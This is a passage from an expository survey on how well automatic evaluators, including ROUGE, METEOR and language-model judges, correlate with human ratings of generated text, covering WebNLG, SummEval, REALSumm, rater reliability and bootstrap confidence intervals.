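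Shimorina concluded that WebNLG follows the pattern known from machine translation, where evaluators correlate well with human ratings on whole systems and much less well on sentences. This fairly describes the correlation between METEOR and semantic adequacy. For the other eight pairings of an evaluator with a human rating criterion, nine systems are too few to tell whether the correlation is higher for whole systems or for single texts.

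### Why averaging raises the correlation

A text's score depends partly on which system wrote it and partly on chance factors specific to that text, such as an awkward name in the input, a lucky match with the reference, or a hurried rater. The evaluator's score for system i on input j is xᵢⱼ = aᵢ + eᵢⱼ and the human rating is zᵢⱼ = bᵢ + fᵢⱼ, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages the system would get over an unlimited number of inputs, and eᵢⱼ and fᵢⱼ are the effects of chance. Averaging over M inputs leaves aᵢ and bᵢ unchanged but divides the variance of the chance effects by M.

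Take the simplest case, where the evaluator gets every system's average exactly right (aᵢ = bᵢ) and its accidents have nothing to do with the raters' accidents. Let V be the variance between systems and W the variance of the accidents on each side. The expected Pearson correlations are then

single texts, pooled: V / (V + W)

averages over M inputs: V / (V + W/M)

If W is nine times V, the correlation on single texts is 0.10. It rises to 0.53 when scores are averaged over 10 inputs, and to 0.96 over 223, the number rated in WebNLG. This evaluator's scores don't distinguish a system's good texts from its bad ones, yet their averages rank the systems almost perfectly.

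Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, such as the overlap evaluators' bias against SumTime-Hybrid's wording. When an evaluator has such a bias, aᵢ and bᵢ differ, and the system-level correlation approaches the correlation between them. This can be lower than the correlation on single texts.

Averaging also makes the estimated correlation less precise, because it reduces 2,007 pairs of scores to nine. A correlation of 0.70 across nine systems has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.93. For a correlation of 0.59 across 2,007 texts, the interval is 0.56 to 0.62, though it should be somewhat wider because the texts share inputs and systems.

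### Restaurants and hotels

A year before Shimorina, *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) reported much lower correlations on single texts. Novikova and colleagues collected 2,460 short texts about restaurants and hotels, of the kind a spoken dialogue system would produce. Three systems that learn from examples wrote the texts, across three datasets. Crowdworkers saw the input facts with two systems' texts side by side and scored each text from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and quality. Novikova and colleagues took the median of three people's scores for each text. They tested 21 evaluators, including BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR and some that ignore references, such as words per sentence.

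The researchers calculated Spearman's coefficient separately for each system on each dataset. The highest positive correlation was 0.33, between informativeness ratings and the number of words per sentence, for one system's restaurant descriptions. The best overlap evaluator on those texts, BLEU counting single words, reached 0.30. For another system's hotel descriptions, no word-based evaluator exceeded 0.09 on informativeness. The highest correlation for random numbers, which the researchers included as a check, was also 0.09.

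Part of the gap between these figures and Shimorina's 0.49 to 0.73 probably comes from how the texts were grouped. Shimorina appears to have pooled the texts of all nine systems, which would make the single-text figures global correlations. Novikova and colleagues kept the systems separate, so their correlations don't reflect how well an evaluator tells good systems from bad ones. The texts and rating scales also differed, so the grouping's share of the gap is unknown.

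They also tested whether an evaluator could pick the better of two systems' texts for the same input, with a tie as a third possible answer. The evaluators were right in 31% to 50% of cases, compared with 25% to 45% for random scores. Most evaluators did not do significantly better than chance.

Despite this, Novikova and colleagues concluded that the evaluators were reliable for whole systems. The evidence is thin, because each of the three datasets contained only two systems, which gives just three comparisons. The system whose texts overlapped more with the references had the higher average rating for informativeness in all three comparisons, for naturalness in two and for quality in one. The evaluators picked the higher-rated system in the three cases where the human ratings differed significantly. On one restaurant dataset, a system trained to raise its BLEU and ROUGE scores had more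 overlap than the other system, but raters found the other system's texts slightly more natural.

#### Bad texts and middling texts

Novikova and colleagues then split the texts by human rating. Correlations between the word-based evaluators and the ratings were 0.3 to 0.5 for texts rated 1 or 2 for informativeness, but barely reached 0.2 for middling and good texts. They concluded that evaluators can help developers find cases where a system does badly.

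This helps to explain the low overall figures. Raters gave 79% of the texts a 5 or 6 for informativeness, and no more than 7% got low ratings, so most of the comparisons were among texts that people thought were fine. But the same result is weak evidence that evaluators can find bad texts, because that requires telling a 2 from a 5, and a correlation calculated only among bad texts shows only that an evaluator can tell a 1 from a 2.

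Their own examples show how that can fail. One system produced "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", where the reference was "the donatello has internet". Raters gave it a 6, but its average overlap score, converted to the same scale, was 1.4. Raters gave a broken sentence about a riverside restaurant a 1, but its overlap score was 2.4. A filter that removed everything below 2 would have kept the broken sentence and discarded the good one.

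### Two judges that agree with each other

Language-model judges show the same gap between single texts and whole systems. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) evaluated texts in five domains: descriptions of Wikidata entries, ice hockey reports, weather forecasts, phone descriptions and chart captions. There were no reference texts, so BLEU and similar metrics could not be used. Instead, two judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, marked the errors in each text, and the number of errors was the text's score.

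Across the five domains, the two judges' error counts had a Pearson correlation of 0.666 on single texts and 0.955 on the averages of 14 models. For weather forecasts alone, the correlations were 0.550 and 0.913. One would expect this rise from averaging over 100 texts per model.

Neither figure involves human judgement, and two judges that overlook the same errors will agree closely with each other. Song and colleagues therefore ran a separate human check on 240 texts. Four systems had each written one text for each of 60 inputs, 12 from each domain. The team used GPT-5.1's own error markings to help choose the inputs, so that every type of error would appear. Three researchers from the project marked the errors.

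Across the four systems, their error counts correlated with GPT-5.1's at 0.94 for phones and for weather, 0.90 for charts, 0.83 for Wikidata and 0.73 for ice hockey. The summary in the main text, "above 0.90", is true of three of the five domains. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant, and none of the five does. The five high correlations are encouraging, but these data couldn't distinguish a very good judge from a mediocre one.

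GPT-5.1 and the human annotators also marked very different numbers of errors, which the correlations do not show. According to the published totals, GPT-5.1 marked 38 errors in the 48 ice hockey texts, while the annotators averaged about 79 each. In the 48 weather texts, it marked 204 and the annotators averaged about 117. A rule such as "reject any text with two or more errors", applied to GPT-5.1's counts, would be too lenient for hockey and too strict for weather.

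Song and colleagues did not calculate agreement between GPT-5.1 and people on single texts, because 12 texts per system and domain would have made it very unstable. They did measure agreement among the three annotators, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.578 on single texts and 0.902 on systems, so averaging makes people look more consistent too.

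### Judges against people on WebNLG-style data

For single texts, the best recent evidence comes from a contest much like WebNLG. In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) gave crowdworkers and four language-model judges the same instructions for rating texts from 1 to 7 on omitted facts, added facts, grammaticality and fluency. Some inputs were true, some were made false by swapping names, and some were invented.

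On single English texts, the correlations between judges and people were mostly between 0.4 and 0.5. For the six systems that had entered every part of the English contest, each averaged over 1,080 texts, the correlations were 0.89 for grammaticality and 0.94 for each of the other three criteria. With six systems, a Spearman coefficient of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swapped pair of neighbours, and 0.89 means two swapped pairs. On omissions, the swapped systems had human averages of 5.58 and 5.57, so people rated them almost equally.

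Disagreement among the crowdworkers explains some of the low correlations on single texts. Their alpha ranged from 0.43 for fluency to 0.67 for additions. If two such raters score each text, even an evaluator that measured true quality perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.8 to 0.9 with their average. The observed correlations of 0.4 or 0.5 are still much lower. The four judges were small or inexpensive models from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

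The older evaluators' system-level results depend heavily on which systems entered. In this contest, METEOR correlated significantly only with grammaticality and fluency, whereas on the 2017 WebNLG ratings it did so only with semantic adequacy. With so few systems, one unusual entrant can determine which criterion an evaluator seems to track. This contest had one, a rule-based program that people ranked in the middle for accuracy and last for language.

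In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) set a harder test, in which a judge must mark the faulty words and name the type of error. On 1,200 data-to-text outputs, language models agreed only moderately with crowdworkers, though some did so about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The researchers also tried several prompts with two open models on 84 texts they had marked up themselves. The best F1 score, which combines the share of markings that were right with the share of errors found, was 0.25 out of 1.

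### Ranking systems or filtering texts

Anyone who uses an evaluator to rank systems should check how many systems its system-level correlation was calculated from. A correlation of 0.94 from six systems is encouraging if the systems to be ranked resemble those six and differ about as much in quality. It is also worth recalculating the correlation with each system left out in turn, because a single outlier can produce most of it.

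The item-level correlation is the relevant figure for filtering one system's texts. A pooled figure, such as the 0.4 to 0.5 from the GEM contest, is probably too high because it includes differences between systems. The pass mark also has to be based on the judge's own scores for texts that people have rated. In the GEM contest, the judges' average grammaticality scores for five of the six systems were at least 6.75 out of 7, while people's averages for the same five were between 5.09 and 6.04.

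Suppose a judge's scores for a company's texts have a correlation of 0.45 with human ratings, and the company discards the tenth of the texts that the judge scores lowest. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the company would discard about three in ten of the texts that people rate in the worst tenth, and the other seven in ten would still reach readers. If the company discarded the same number of texts at random, it would remove about one in ten of the worst texts.

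## SummEval: experts and crowdworkers rate the same summaries

In the first forecast experiment, NIST's correlation with the ratings was nearly the same for experts and other readers. The results differed greatly for the news summaries in the SummEval collection, where three experts and five crowdworkers rated each of 1,600 summaries. One language-model judge has a correlation of 0.57 with the experts' coherence ratings but 0.03 with the crowdworkers'.

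### Two panels and four qualities

As Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues describe in *SummEval* (2020), they picked the collection's 100 articles at random and took the summaries from 16 systems published between 2017 and 2019. Some of the systems copy whole sentences from the article and others write their own. Raters scored every summary from 1 to 5 for four qualities:

- coherence: whether the sentences build on one another and form an organised whole
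- consistency: whether the article supports everything in the summary
- fluency: whether the individual sentences are grammatical and free of formatting problems
- relevance: whether the summary keeps the important content and leaves out repetition and excess detail

The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had to live in the United States, Britain or Australia and have at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97% or more. Pay averaged $12 an hour. The experts were three people who had written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Both groups had the same instructions and saw the article beside sets of five summaries.

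Fabbri and colleagues averaged the ratings within each panel and found a correlation close to 0 between the two sets of averages. For example, the experts gave a clear and accurate summary of an article about a Queen's guard who slipped 5 for every quality, while the crowd's averages were between 3.4 and 3.8. Another summary contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that the crowdworkers had formed a general impression of each summary and let it influence all four scores. They used only the experts' ratings to test ROUGE and the other evaluators.

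### Krippendorff's alpha and the experts' second round

Before using a panel's ratings as a standard, researchers usually check how well its members agree. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which Song and colleagues also used for their annotators:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same summary, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the collection. Some versions use another measure of distance instead of the squared difference. Alpha is negative if ratings of the same summary differ more, on average, than ratings from the whole collection.

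The experts at first agreed with one another slightly less than the crowdworkers did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49. Such low figures are normal. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, reviewed 135 papers with human evaluations of generated text and found that most of the ratings fell short of the usual thresholds for agreement. They attribute this to the variability of human language and recommend reporting the correlation between raters as well as their agreement.

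Fabbri and colleagues then had the experts do a second round. If one expert's score was more than two points from another's and the other two scores were within a point of each other, the expert with the outlying score had to review it. If scores differed by more than two points and no two were within a point of each other, all three experts reviewed theirs. They could see each other's first scores and discussed contested cases when necessary. After this round, alpha rose to 0.71.

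Some of this rise must come from correcting slips, such as a misread sentence. But alpha would have risen even if nobody's second opinion was better than their first. The rule picked out the largest gaps, which affect alpha most because it is based on squared differences, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Errors that all three experts shared didn't trigger a second look. Fabbri and colleagues warned that seeing the other scores could pull the experts towards the first-round average, and encouraged them to remain critical.

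An evaluator that correlates well with SummEval's expert ratings is matching the scores three people settled on after seeing each other's. Those scores may be a better standard than three separate opinions, but the rise in alpha isn't evidence that they are.

### The same judge against each panel

Narayanan used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to rate all 1,600 summaries, then correlated each model's scores with each panel's average ratings. These are global Pearson correlations, calculated over all the summaries together. The first two columns of figures are for the largest model.

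| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The other columns are evidence that neither a poor judge nor careless crowdworkers explain the low correlations in the second column. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, because each one's ratings correlated at above 0.6 with the average of the other four. Averaged over the four qualities, the judge's correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, though with a dip at 3 billion parameters. Its correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 at every size.

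Narayanan also tested whether the crowdworkers had rated general quality four times instead of rating four separate qualities. If so, their overall scores should correlate with the experts' overall scores, even where the scores for separate qualities don't. The correlation was only 0.07. The crowdworkers' ratings also had little correlation with summary length (−0.01 to 0.09), so they weren't simply rewarding longer or shorter summaries.

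The cause is still unknown. The panels differed in expertise, but the experts also had a second round, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who the raters were. The second round alone seems unlikely to have produced such a gap, since the experts revisited only the ratings on which they were far apart. Narayanan points to a similar case in machine translation, where Freitag and colleagues found in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems differently and that some automatic evaluators agreed more closely with the professionals.

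Another re-analysis had the same problem because it pooled the expert and crowd ratings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* estimates one quality score per summary from all eight human ratings, five of which come from the crowd, and another from the ratings of its language-model judges. For the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.41. It rose to 0.69 when the human estimates came from the experts alone. The correlation therefore depends on the choice of human raters as well as on the judges, which a reader given only one of these figures could easily miss.

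### What the crowd's ratings vary with

To see what each panel responded to, Narayanan calculated eta-squared (η²), the share of the variation in a set of scores that lies between groups:

η² = Σ n_g (z̄_g − z̄)² / Σ (z − z̄)²

z is a text's score, z̄ the average over all texts, z̄_g the average of group g, and n_g the number of texts in that group. The numerator sums over groups and the denominator over texts. If the groups are systems, η² is 1 when all texts from the same system get the same score and 0 when all systems have the same average. In the nine-text example at the start, the human ratings have an η² of 0.5 both by system and by input.

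Random scores would usually give a value slightly above 0, because group averages differ a little by chance. The expected value is the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of texts minus one. This is 0.009 for SummEval's 16 systems and 0.062 for its 100 articles.

For the experts, η² by system was between 0.18 and 0.34, depending on the quality rated. For the crowd it was between 0.006 and 0.012, which is what chance would give if the summaries were assigned to the 16 systems at random. A system-level correlation with the crowd's average ratings would therefore mostly be a correlation with noise. By article, the crowd's η² was between 0.11 and 0.16, clearly above chance, so the workers did respond to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common.

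Narayanan concludes that the crowd's ratings vary mainly by article, but articles and systems together account for at most 17% of the variance in the crowd's average ratings. Narayanan estimates that about 83% of that variance reflects something on which the workers agree. Roughly two-thirds of the variance must then come from differences between individual summaries, where the workers agreed about something that the experts' ratings don't reflect at all.

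A clerical error could produce the same pattern. If the crowd's ratings had been attached to the wrong systems' summaries of the same article, the workers would still agree with one another and the articles would still differ, but the differences between systems would vanish, along with nearly all of the correlation with the experts. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but Narayanan's check of the data could not have detected it, because it reproduced the published alphas, which such a mix-up would leave unchanged.

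A high η² doesn't show that a panel's ratings are right, because a panel that preferred longer summaries would also get a high η². In SummEval, summary length (on a logarithmic scale) has an η² of 0.34 by system, as high as the experts' highest figure.

### The ceiling set by unreliable ratings

Even a perfect evaluator can't correlate perfectly with ratings that contain chance errors. To work out how high it can get, write a text's average rating as z = t + e. Here t is the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give, and e is the error from having only a few of them. If e is unrelated to t, the variances add up, and the panel's reliability R is the share that comes from t:

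R = Var(t) / Var(z) = Var(t) / [ Var(t) + Var(e) ]

R is also the expected correlation between this panel and a second panel of the same kind and size, because the two share only t.

Now take an evaluator that returns exactly t for every text. Its covariance with the ratings is Var(t), because e adds nothing. Its correlation with them is therefore

Var(t) / √[ Var(t) × Var(z) ] = √[ Var(t) / Var(z) ] = √R

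Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives this ceiling for collections where some texts have more ratings, or more disagreement, than others. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, so it is higher than the correlation between two panels. With a reliability of 0.79, a second panel would correlate with the first at 0.79, while a perfect evaluator would reach 0.89 because only the panel's ratings would contain errors.

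More raters mean smaller errors. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) gives a version of the formula in which the variance of a single rating is divided by the number of ratings per text. The older Spearman–Brown formula does the same job starting from R₁, the reliability of one rater:

R_k = kR₁ / [ 1 + (k − 1)R₁ ]

Narayanan estimates R₁ at 0.56 for the experts' coherence ratings. The ceiling would then be 0.75 with one expert, 0.89 with the three used, and 0.96 with ten. The crowd's R₁ for coherence is lower, at 0.49, but its ceiling is 0.91 with five workers per summary.

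A ceiling helps show whether a low correlation comes from the evaluator or from the human ratings. Cumlin gives the example of a program that predicts how people will rate recorded speech. Its correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.87 on the whole collection but 0.39 on clips with bursts of distortion. The ceiling was also lower for those clips, at 0.70 instead of 0.95. The ratings therefore explain part of the drop, but the program could still improve considerably.

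Researchers sometimes divide the observed correlation by √R to estimate what it would be with error-free ratings. On coherence, this raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64, but its correlation with the crowd stays at 0.03. The correlation between the experts and the crowd, corrected for errors in both sets of ratings, is still below 0.1 for every quality.

The correction can't do more because t is only what raters of this kind agree on, and they may agree on something other than the intended quality. Following educational testing, *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ties reliability to random errors, which cancel out over repeated measurements. Systematic errors remain and make a measurement invalid however reliable it is.

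Suppose t = q + b, where q is the quality the researchers want to measure and b is something else that all the raters respond to, such as how interesting they find the story. Let q have a variance of 1, b a variance of 3 and the chance errors a variance of 1, all unrelated to one another. The reliability is then (1 + 3) / 5 = 0.8, which looks good. An evaluator that measures q perfectly has a correlation of 1/√5 = 0.45 with the ratings, or 0.50 after correction. One that measures only b has a much higher correlation of 3/√15 = 0.77, or 0.87 after correction, even though it measures the wrong thing. If b varied more, the panel would be more reliable and the gap between the two correlations would be wider.

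The experts' second round causes a further problem because Cumlin's estimate assumes that raters' errors are unrelated. By then the experts had seen each other's scores, so any error that spread from one to another counts as agreement. Treating alpha as a rough estimate of R₁ gives a ceiling of 0.82 for the first round and 0.94 for the second. Any part of that rise that comes from conformity is spurious and makes evaluators look further from perfect than they are.

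### Negative agreement on fluency

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* tested two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, against the median of the three expert ratings. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, which suggests that the judges tended to rate fluency in the opposite direction from the experts.

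Across the full collection, the judges' fluency scores (before rounding) correlated positively with the experts', with a Kendall's tau of 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen. The negative alphas come from how the judges used the scale. The experts' median was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and both judges usually scored lower. Gemma matched the experts' score on 13% of the summaries and Qwen on 25%.

Alpha can be negative even when correlation is perfect. Suppose experts rate four summaries 5, 5, 5 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 3, 3 and 2. Every correlation coefficient is 1. But the two ratings of each summary differ by two points, so Dₒ is 4. Two ratings drawn at random from the eight have an average squared difference of 2.71, so alpha is 1 − 4/2.71 = −0.47.

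The judges may have been strict because the summaries are all in lower case and SummEval's definition of fluency, which their prompt repeated, mentions capitalisation errors. If so, they applied the written definition more literally than the experts did.

The study also adjusted the judges' scores to the experts' scale without changing their order, which raised alpha on fluency to 0.29 for both Gemma and Qwen. A model trained to predict the expert ratings from the probabilities that the judges assigned to each score reached 0.38 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. One trained on the judges' internal activations reached 0.56 and 0.60. Most of the apparent failure was therefore due to scale, though the judges' activations contained some information about fluency that their scores lacked.

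The mismatch does not affect a ranking of systems if the judge is equally strict with all of them, but a pass mark of 4 would reject many summaries that the experts considered flawless.

### Whether the four ratings measure four things

A correlation with "coherence" ratings is evidence about coherence only if the raters distinguished it from the other qualities. Xiao and colleagues tested this on a copy of SummEval with 17 systems and 1,700 summaries, using a method from psychology that compares two kinds of correlation. If coherence and relevance are separate, two experts' coherence scores should correlate much more strongly than one expert's coherence and relevance scores.

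Different experts' coherence scores correlated with each other at a Kendall's tau of 0.69 to 0.81, and their relevance scores at 0.72 to 0.79. A single expert's coherence and relevance scores correlated almost as strongly, at 0.65 to 0.71. Most other pairs of qualities correlated less strongly.

Xiao and colleagues then fitted a model in which four hidden qualities explain the twelve sets of ratings (three experts times four qualities). It fitted well, which supports treating the four qualities as different. But the estimated correlation between coherence and relevance was 0.86, so the two share about three-quarters of their variance. The correlation between consistency and fluency was 0.68, and the other pairs had correlations between 0.51 and 0.64. This overlap could arise because the experts didn't fully distinguish between the qualities, or because systems that pick the right sentences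 also tend to put them in a sensible order. Ratings of summaries from real systems can't separate the two explanations.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More* reports a sharper contrast between the panels. It calculated alpha between each pair of qualities within a panel, treating the scores for coherence and fluency, for example, as if they came from two raters. The crowd's alphas were all between 0.36 and 0.57. The experts' were 0.52 for coherence with relevance, 0.43 for consistency with fluency, and slightly negative for the other four pairs. It concludes that the experts distinguished between the qualities and the crowd hardly did.

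Much of this contrast again comes from differences in rating level. The experts gave most summaries close to 5 for consistency and fluency but lower scores for coherence and relevance, and alpha counts such a difference in level as disagreement. The most common crowd rating was 4 for all four qualities. The panels are much closer when compared by correlation, which ignores levels. Narayanan found an average correlation between qualities of 0.54 for the crowd and 0.44 for the experts.

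The overlap makes it hard to tell which quality a judge has measured. Xiao and colleagues ran G-Eval with GPT-4 and a separate prompt for each quality. Across the 17 systems, the coherence prompt's scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, which would normally count as good evidence for the judge, but they had a tau of 0.75 with both the fluency and the relevance ratings. The fluency prompt's scores had a lower tau with the fluency ratings, 0.60. With 17 systems these differences are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that each prompt measured its own quality. To support it, a study would have to show that a judge's coherence scores correlate more strongly with coherence ratings than with the other ratings.

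The overlap is only partial, however, and that complicates the other finding of *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. The study uses a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that separates how good a piece of work is from how strict its markers are:

log [ P(c + 1) / P(c) ] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

The left side is the log odds that a rater gives a score of c + 1 instead of c. The odds rise with the summary's quality θ and fall with the rater's strictness ρ, the difficulty τ of that step on the scale, and δ, which is larger for qualities on which high scores are rare. In the study, a summary is "hard" to judge on a given quality if its actual ratings are far from the model's predictions.

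Different cases were hard for people and for the 17 judges, and the correlation between their hardness scores was only 0.15. With the median as the dividing line, 75% of the summaries were hard for the judges on consistency, compared with 51% for people. On coherence, 35% were hard for the judges and 57% for people.

But the model has only one θ per summary for all four qualities. If every rater gave a summary 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency, the model would predict something in between for both, and the summary would count as hard even though the raters agreed perfectly. Among people, hardness did follow disagreement closely, and its Spearman correlation with a weighted measure of agreement ranged from −0.83 to −0.87. Among the judges, the correlation was weaker, from −0.37 to −0.62. Some summaries counted as hard for the judges may therefore be ones where the judges distinguished between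 the four qualities.

### Old summaries and no second collection

Narayanan looked at 13 collections used for testing judges and found no other that allows the same comparison on single texts, so it isn't known how often panels diverge as widely as SummEval's. Most of the collections don't have two identifiable groups rating the same texts, and some publish only merged scores. WMT's translation data allow the comparison only for whole systems.

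The summaries are also old, with the best systems in the collection, BART, T5 and Pegasus, all dating from 2019. The experts already rated BART above the news sites' own summaries on all four qualities. Many of the news sites' summaries are strings of bullet points, some with links to other stories.

Of the 17 sets of summaries for which Fabbri and colleagues published average ratings, 12 scored above 4.8 out of 5 for consistency. Two systems scored far lower, at 3.27 and 3.40, and account for 78% of the variance between the 17 averages. An automatic evaluator could therefore achieve a high system-level Pearson correlation just by giving these two systems low scores, as with pCRU-random in the forecast study.

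## ROUGE: agreement falls when the systems compared are close

A researcher with a new summariser usually compares it with the best earlier systems, which are likely to be about as good. But the system-level correlation between human ratings and an evaluator such as ROUGE also includes much easier comparisons, between good systems and bad ones. When Deutsch and colleagues recalculated this correlation using only systems with similar ROUGE scores, it fell almost to zero.

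They started from the usual figures for all pairs of systems. Across the 16 systems in SummEval, ROUGE-1 had a Kendall's tau of 0.45 with the experts' relevance ratings. In REALSumm, a second collection of rated news summaries, its tau was 0.73 across 25 systems. This means that ROUGE-1 scores and human ratings ordered about 87 of the 120 pairs in SummEval the same way, and about 260 of the 300 in REALSumm.

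### Ratings that count facts

*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) presents REALSumm, which is built from 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Eleven of its systems are extractive (they copy sentences from the article) and 14 are abstractive (they write their own).

In REALSumm, the human rating of a summary is the share of the reference summary's facts that it covers. REALSumm split each reference into short statements, 10.5 on average, and had four crowdworkers mark which of them a system's summary implied. For each article, it dropped the worker who disagreed most often with the majority, then took a majority vote. One reference about a football match gave 13 statements, including "Bayern Munich beat Porto" and "Bayern Munich reached semi-finals". The summary by the system BART covered seven, so it scored 7/13, or 0.54.

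This is a cheaper version of the Pyramid score that assessors used at TAC. Zhang and Bansal (2021), in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, write that researchers consider Pyramid more objective than ratings on a five-point scale. But it mainly measures recall, as *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) acknowledges, so a summary loses no points for repetition or bad grammar.

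REALSumm's raters compared each summary with the single reference that ROUGE also uses, while SummEval's experts judged relevance against the article. This may be one reason ROUGE-1 has a higher tau on REALSumm.

### How uncertain the usual correlation is

An earlier study by the same team, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, estimated how much such correlations could change with other systems and articles. They used the bootstrap, which treats the existing data as a stand-in for all the data one might have collected. For SummEval, it works as follows:

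1. Draw 16 systems at random from the 16, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 100 articles from the 100 in the same way.
3. Fill a new table with the evaluator's scores and the human ratings for the chosen systems and articles, and calculate the correlation.
4. Repeat many times and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The rest span the 95% confidence interval.

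For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the interval for tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 would put more than half of the pairs in the wrong order at the low end of this range and fewer than a tenth at the high end. On the TAC 2008 summaries, which come from more than three times as many systems, the interval was much narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

One can also redraw only the systems or only the articles. To compare these options with redrawing both, Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and articles in half at random 1,000 times. Each time, they calculated an interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation from the other. They used the Pearson correlation of QAEval, an evaluator that turns the reference into questions and counts how many of them a summary answers. On SummEval, the interval contained the other half's correlation in 98% of trials when they redrew both systems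 and articles, 81% with only systems, and 70% with only articles.

They took 95% as the target and recommended redrawing both the articles and the systems. But the correlation from the second half has its own sampling error, so a correct 95% interval should contain it only about 83% of the time if the errors are normally distributed. By that standard, redrawing only the articles still gives intervals that are too narrow, and redrawing both probably gives intervals that are too wide on SummEval. ROUGE-2's interval may therefore be somewhat too wide, though any sound method would give a wide one with 16 systems.

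Two evaluators with wide, overlapping intervals can still differ significantly, because they score the same summaries and are compared with the same human ratings. The 2021 study tested for a difference with a permutation test, which puts the two evaluators' scores on a common scale, swaps them for about half of the summaries, chosen at random, and recalculates the gap between the two correlations. If the evaluators are equally good, swapping should make no difference on average. The p-value is the share of random swaps that produce a larger gap than the original one.

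With this test, BERTScore and QAEval were significantly better than several other evaluators at ranking systems on TAC 2008 and SummEval. None of the others consistently beat ROUGE.

The choice of significance test also matters. The researchers made a deliberately worse version of ROUGE-1 that used only a random share of each summary's words, and checked how often each test showed the original to be significantly better. The permutation test showed this most often. Williams' test, the usual choice in machine translation, almost never showed it at the system level. Williams' test needs high correlations to work well. When the researchers lowered the average correlation in one set of translation results from 0.9 to 0.6, the number of significant differences fell from 81 to 3.

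### More articles for ROUGE, but not for the raters

In 2022, Deutsch and colleagues calculated the correlation using the evaluator's average score over all 11,490 test articles, the figure that researchers publish, instead of its average over the 100 articles with human ratings. They still averaged the human ratings over those 100 articles.

Scoring the systems on 11,490 articles instead of 100 removed about 99% of the sampling variance in the evaluators' average scores. An evaluator's rankings of the systems on two random sets of 100 articles typically had a tau of 0.6 to 0.8, compared with close to 1 on two random sets of 11,490.

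Scoring thousands more articles narrowed the 95% intervals for the correlation with human ratings by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. These figures come from resampling only the articles, so they describe the uncertainty for these particular systems. When the researchers resampled the systems as well, the intervals narrowed by only 14% and 12%, so the extra articles don't make up for having only 16 or 25 systems.

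The human rankings also remained noisy. Rankings from two random sets of 100 articles had a tau of at most 0.80 to 0.85 with each other. On SummEval, a new set of articles would therefore reverse the human ranking of about 9 to 12 of the 120 system pairs.

### Systems within half a ROUGE point

Deutsch and colleagues measured the usual gap between competing systems in 23 summarisation papers from 2020 and 2021 that reported ROUGE-1 on the CNN and Daily Mail test set. The new system did not always score highest, and the two best systems in each paper differed by 0.49 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. The gap was below half a point in 12 papers and above one point in only one.

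They then recalculated tau using only pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by less than 0.5. It fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on SummEval and from 0.73 to 0.0 on REALSumm.

These figures rest on very few comparisons. On SummEval, 24 of the 120 pairs of systems were this close. A tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ordered 13 of them as the experts did and 11 the other way round. If the 24 pairs were independent, the 95% interval for this tau would run from about −0.3 to 0.45. The actual uncertainty is greater because each system appears in several pairs.

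BERTScore did better, but its agreement with people also fell for close systems. Its tau on SummEval was 0.77 for all pairs and 0.42 for the fifth of pairs with the closest BERTScores. It ordered about 106 of the 120 pairs and 17 of the closest 24 as people did. Half of its 14 errors were therefore among the closest fifth, compared with a third of ROUGE-1's 33 errors.

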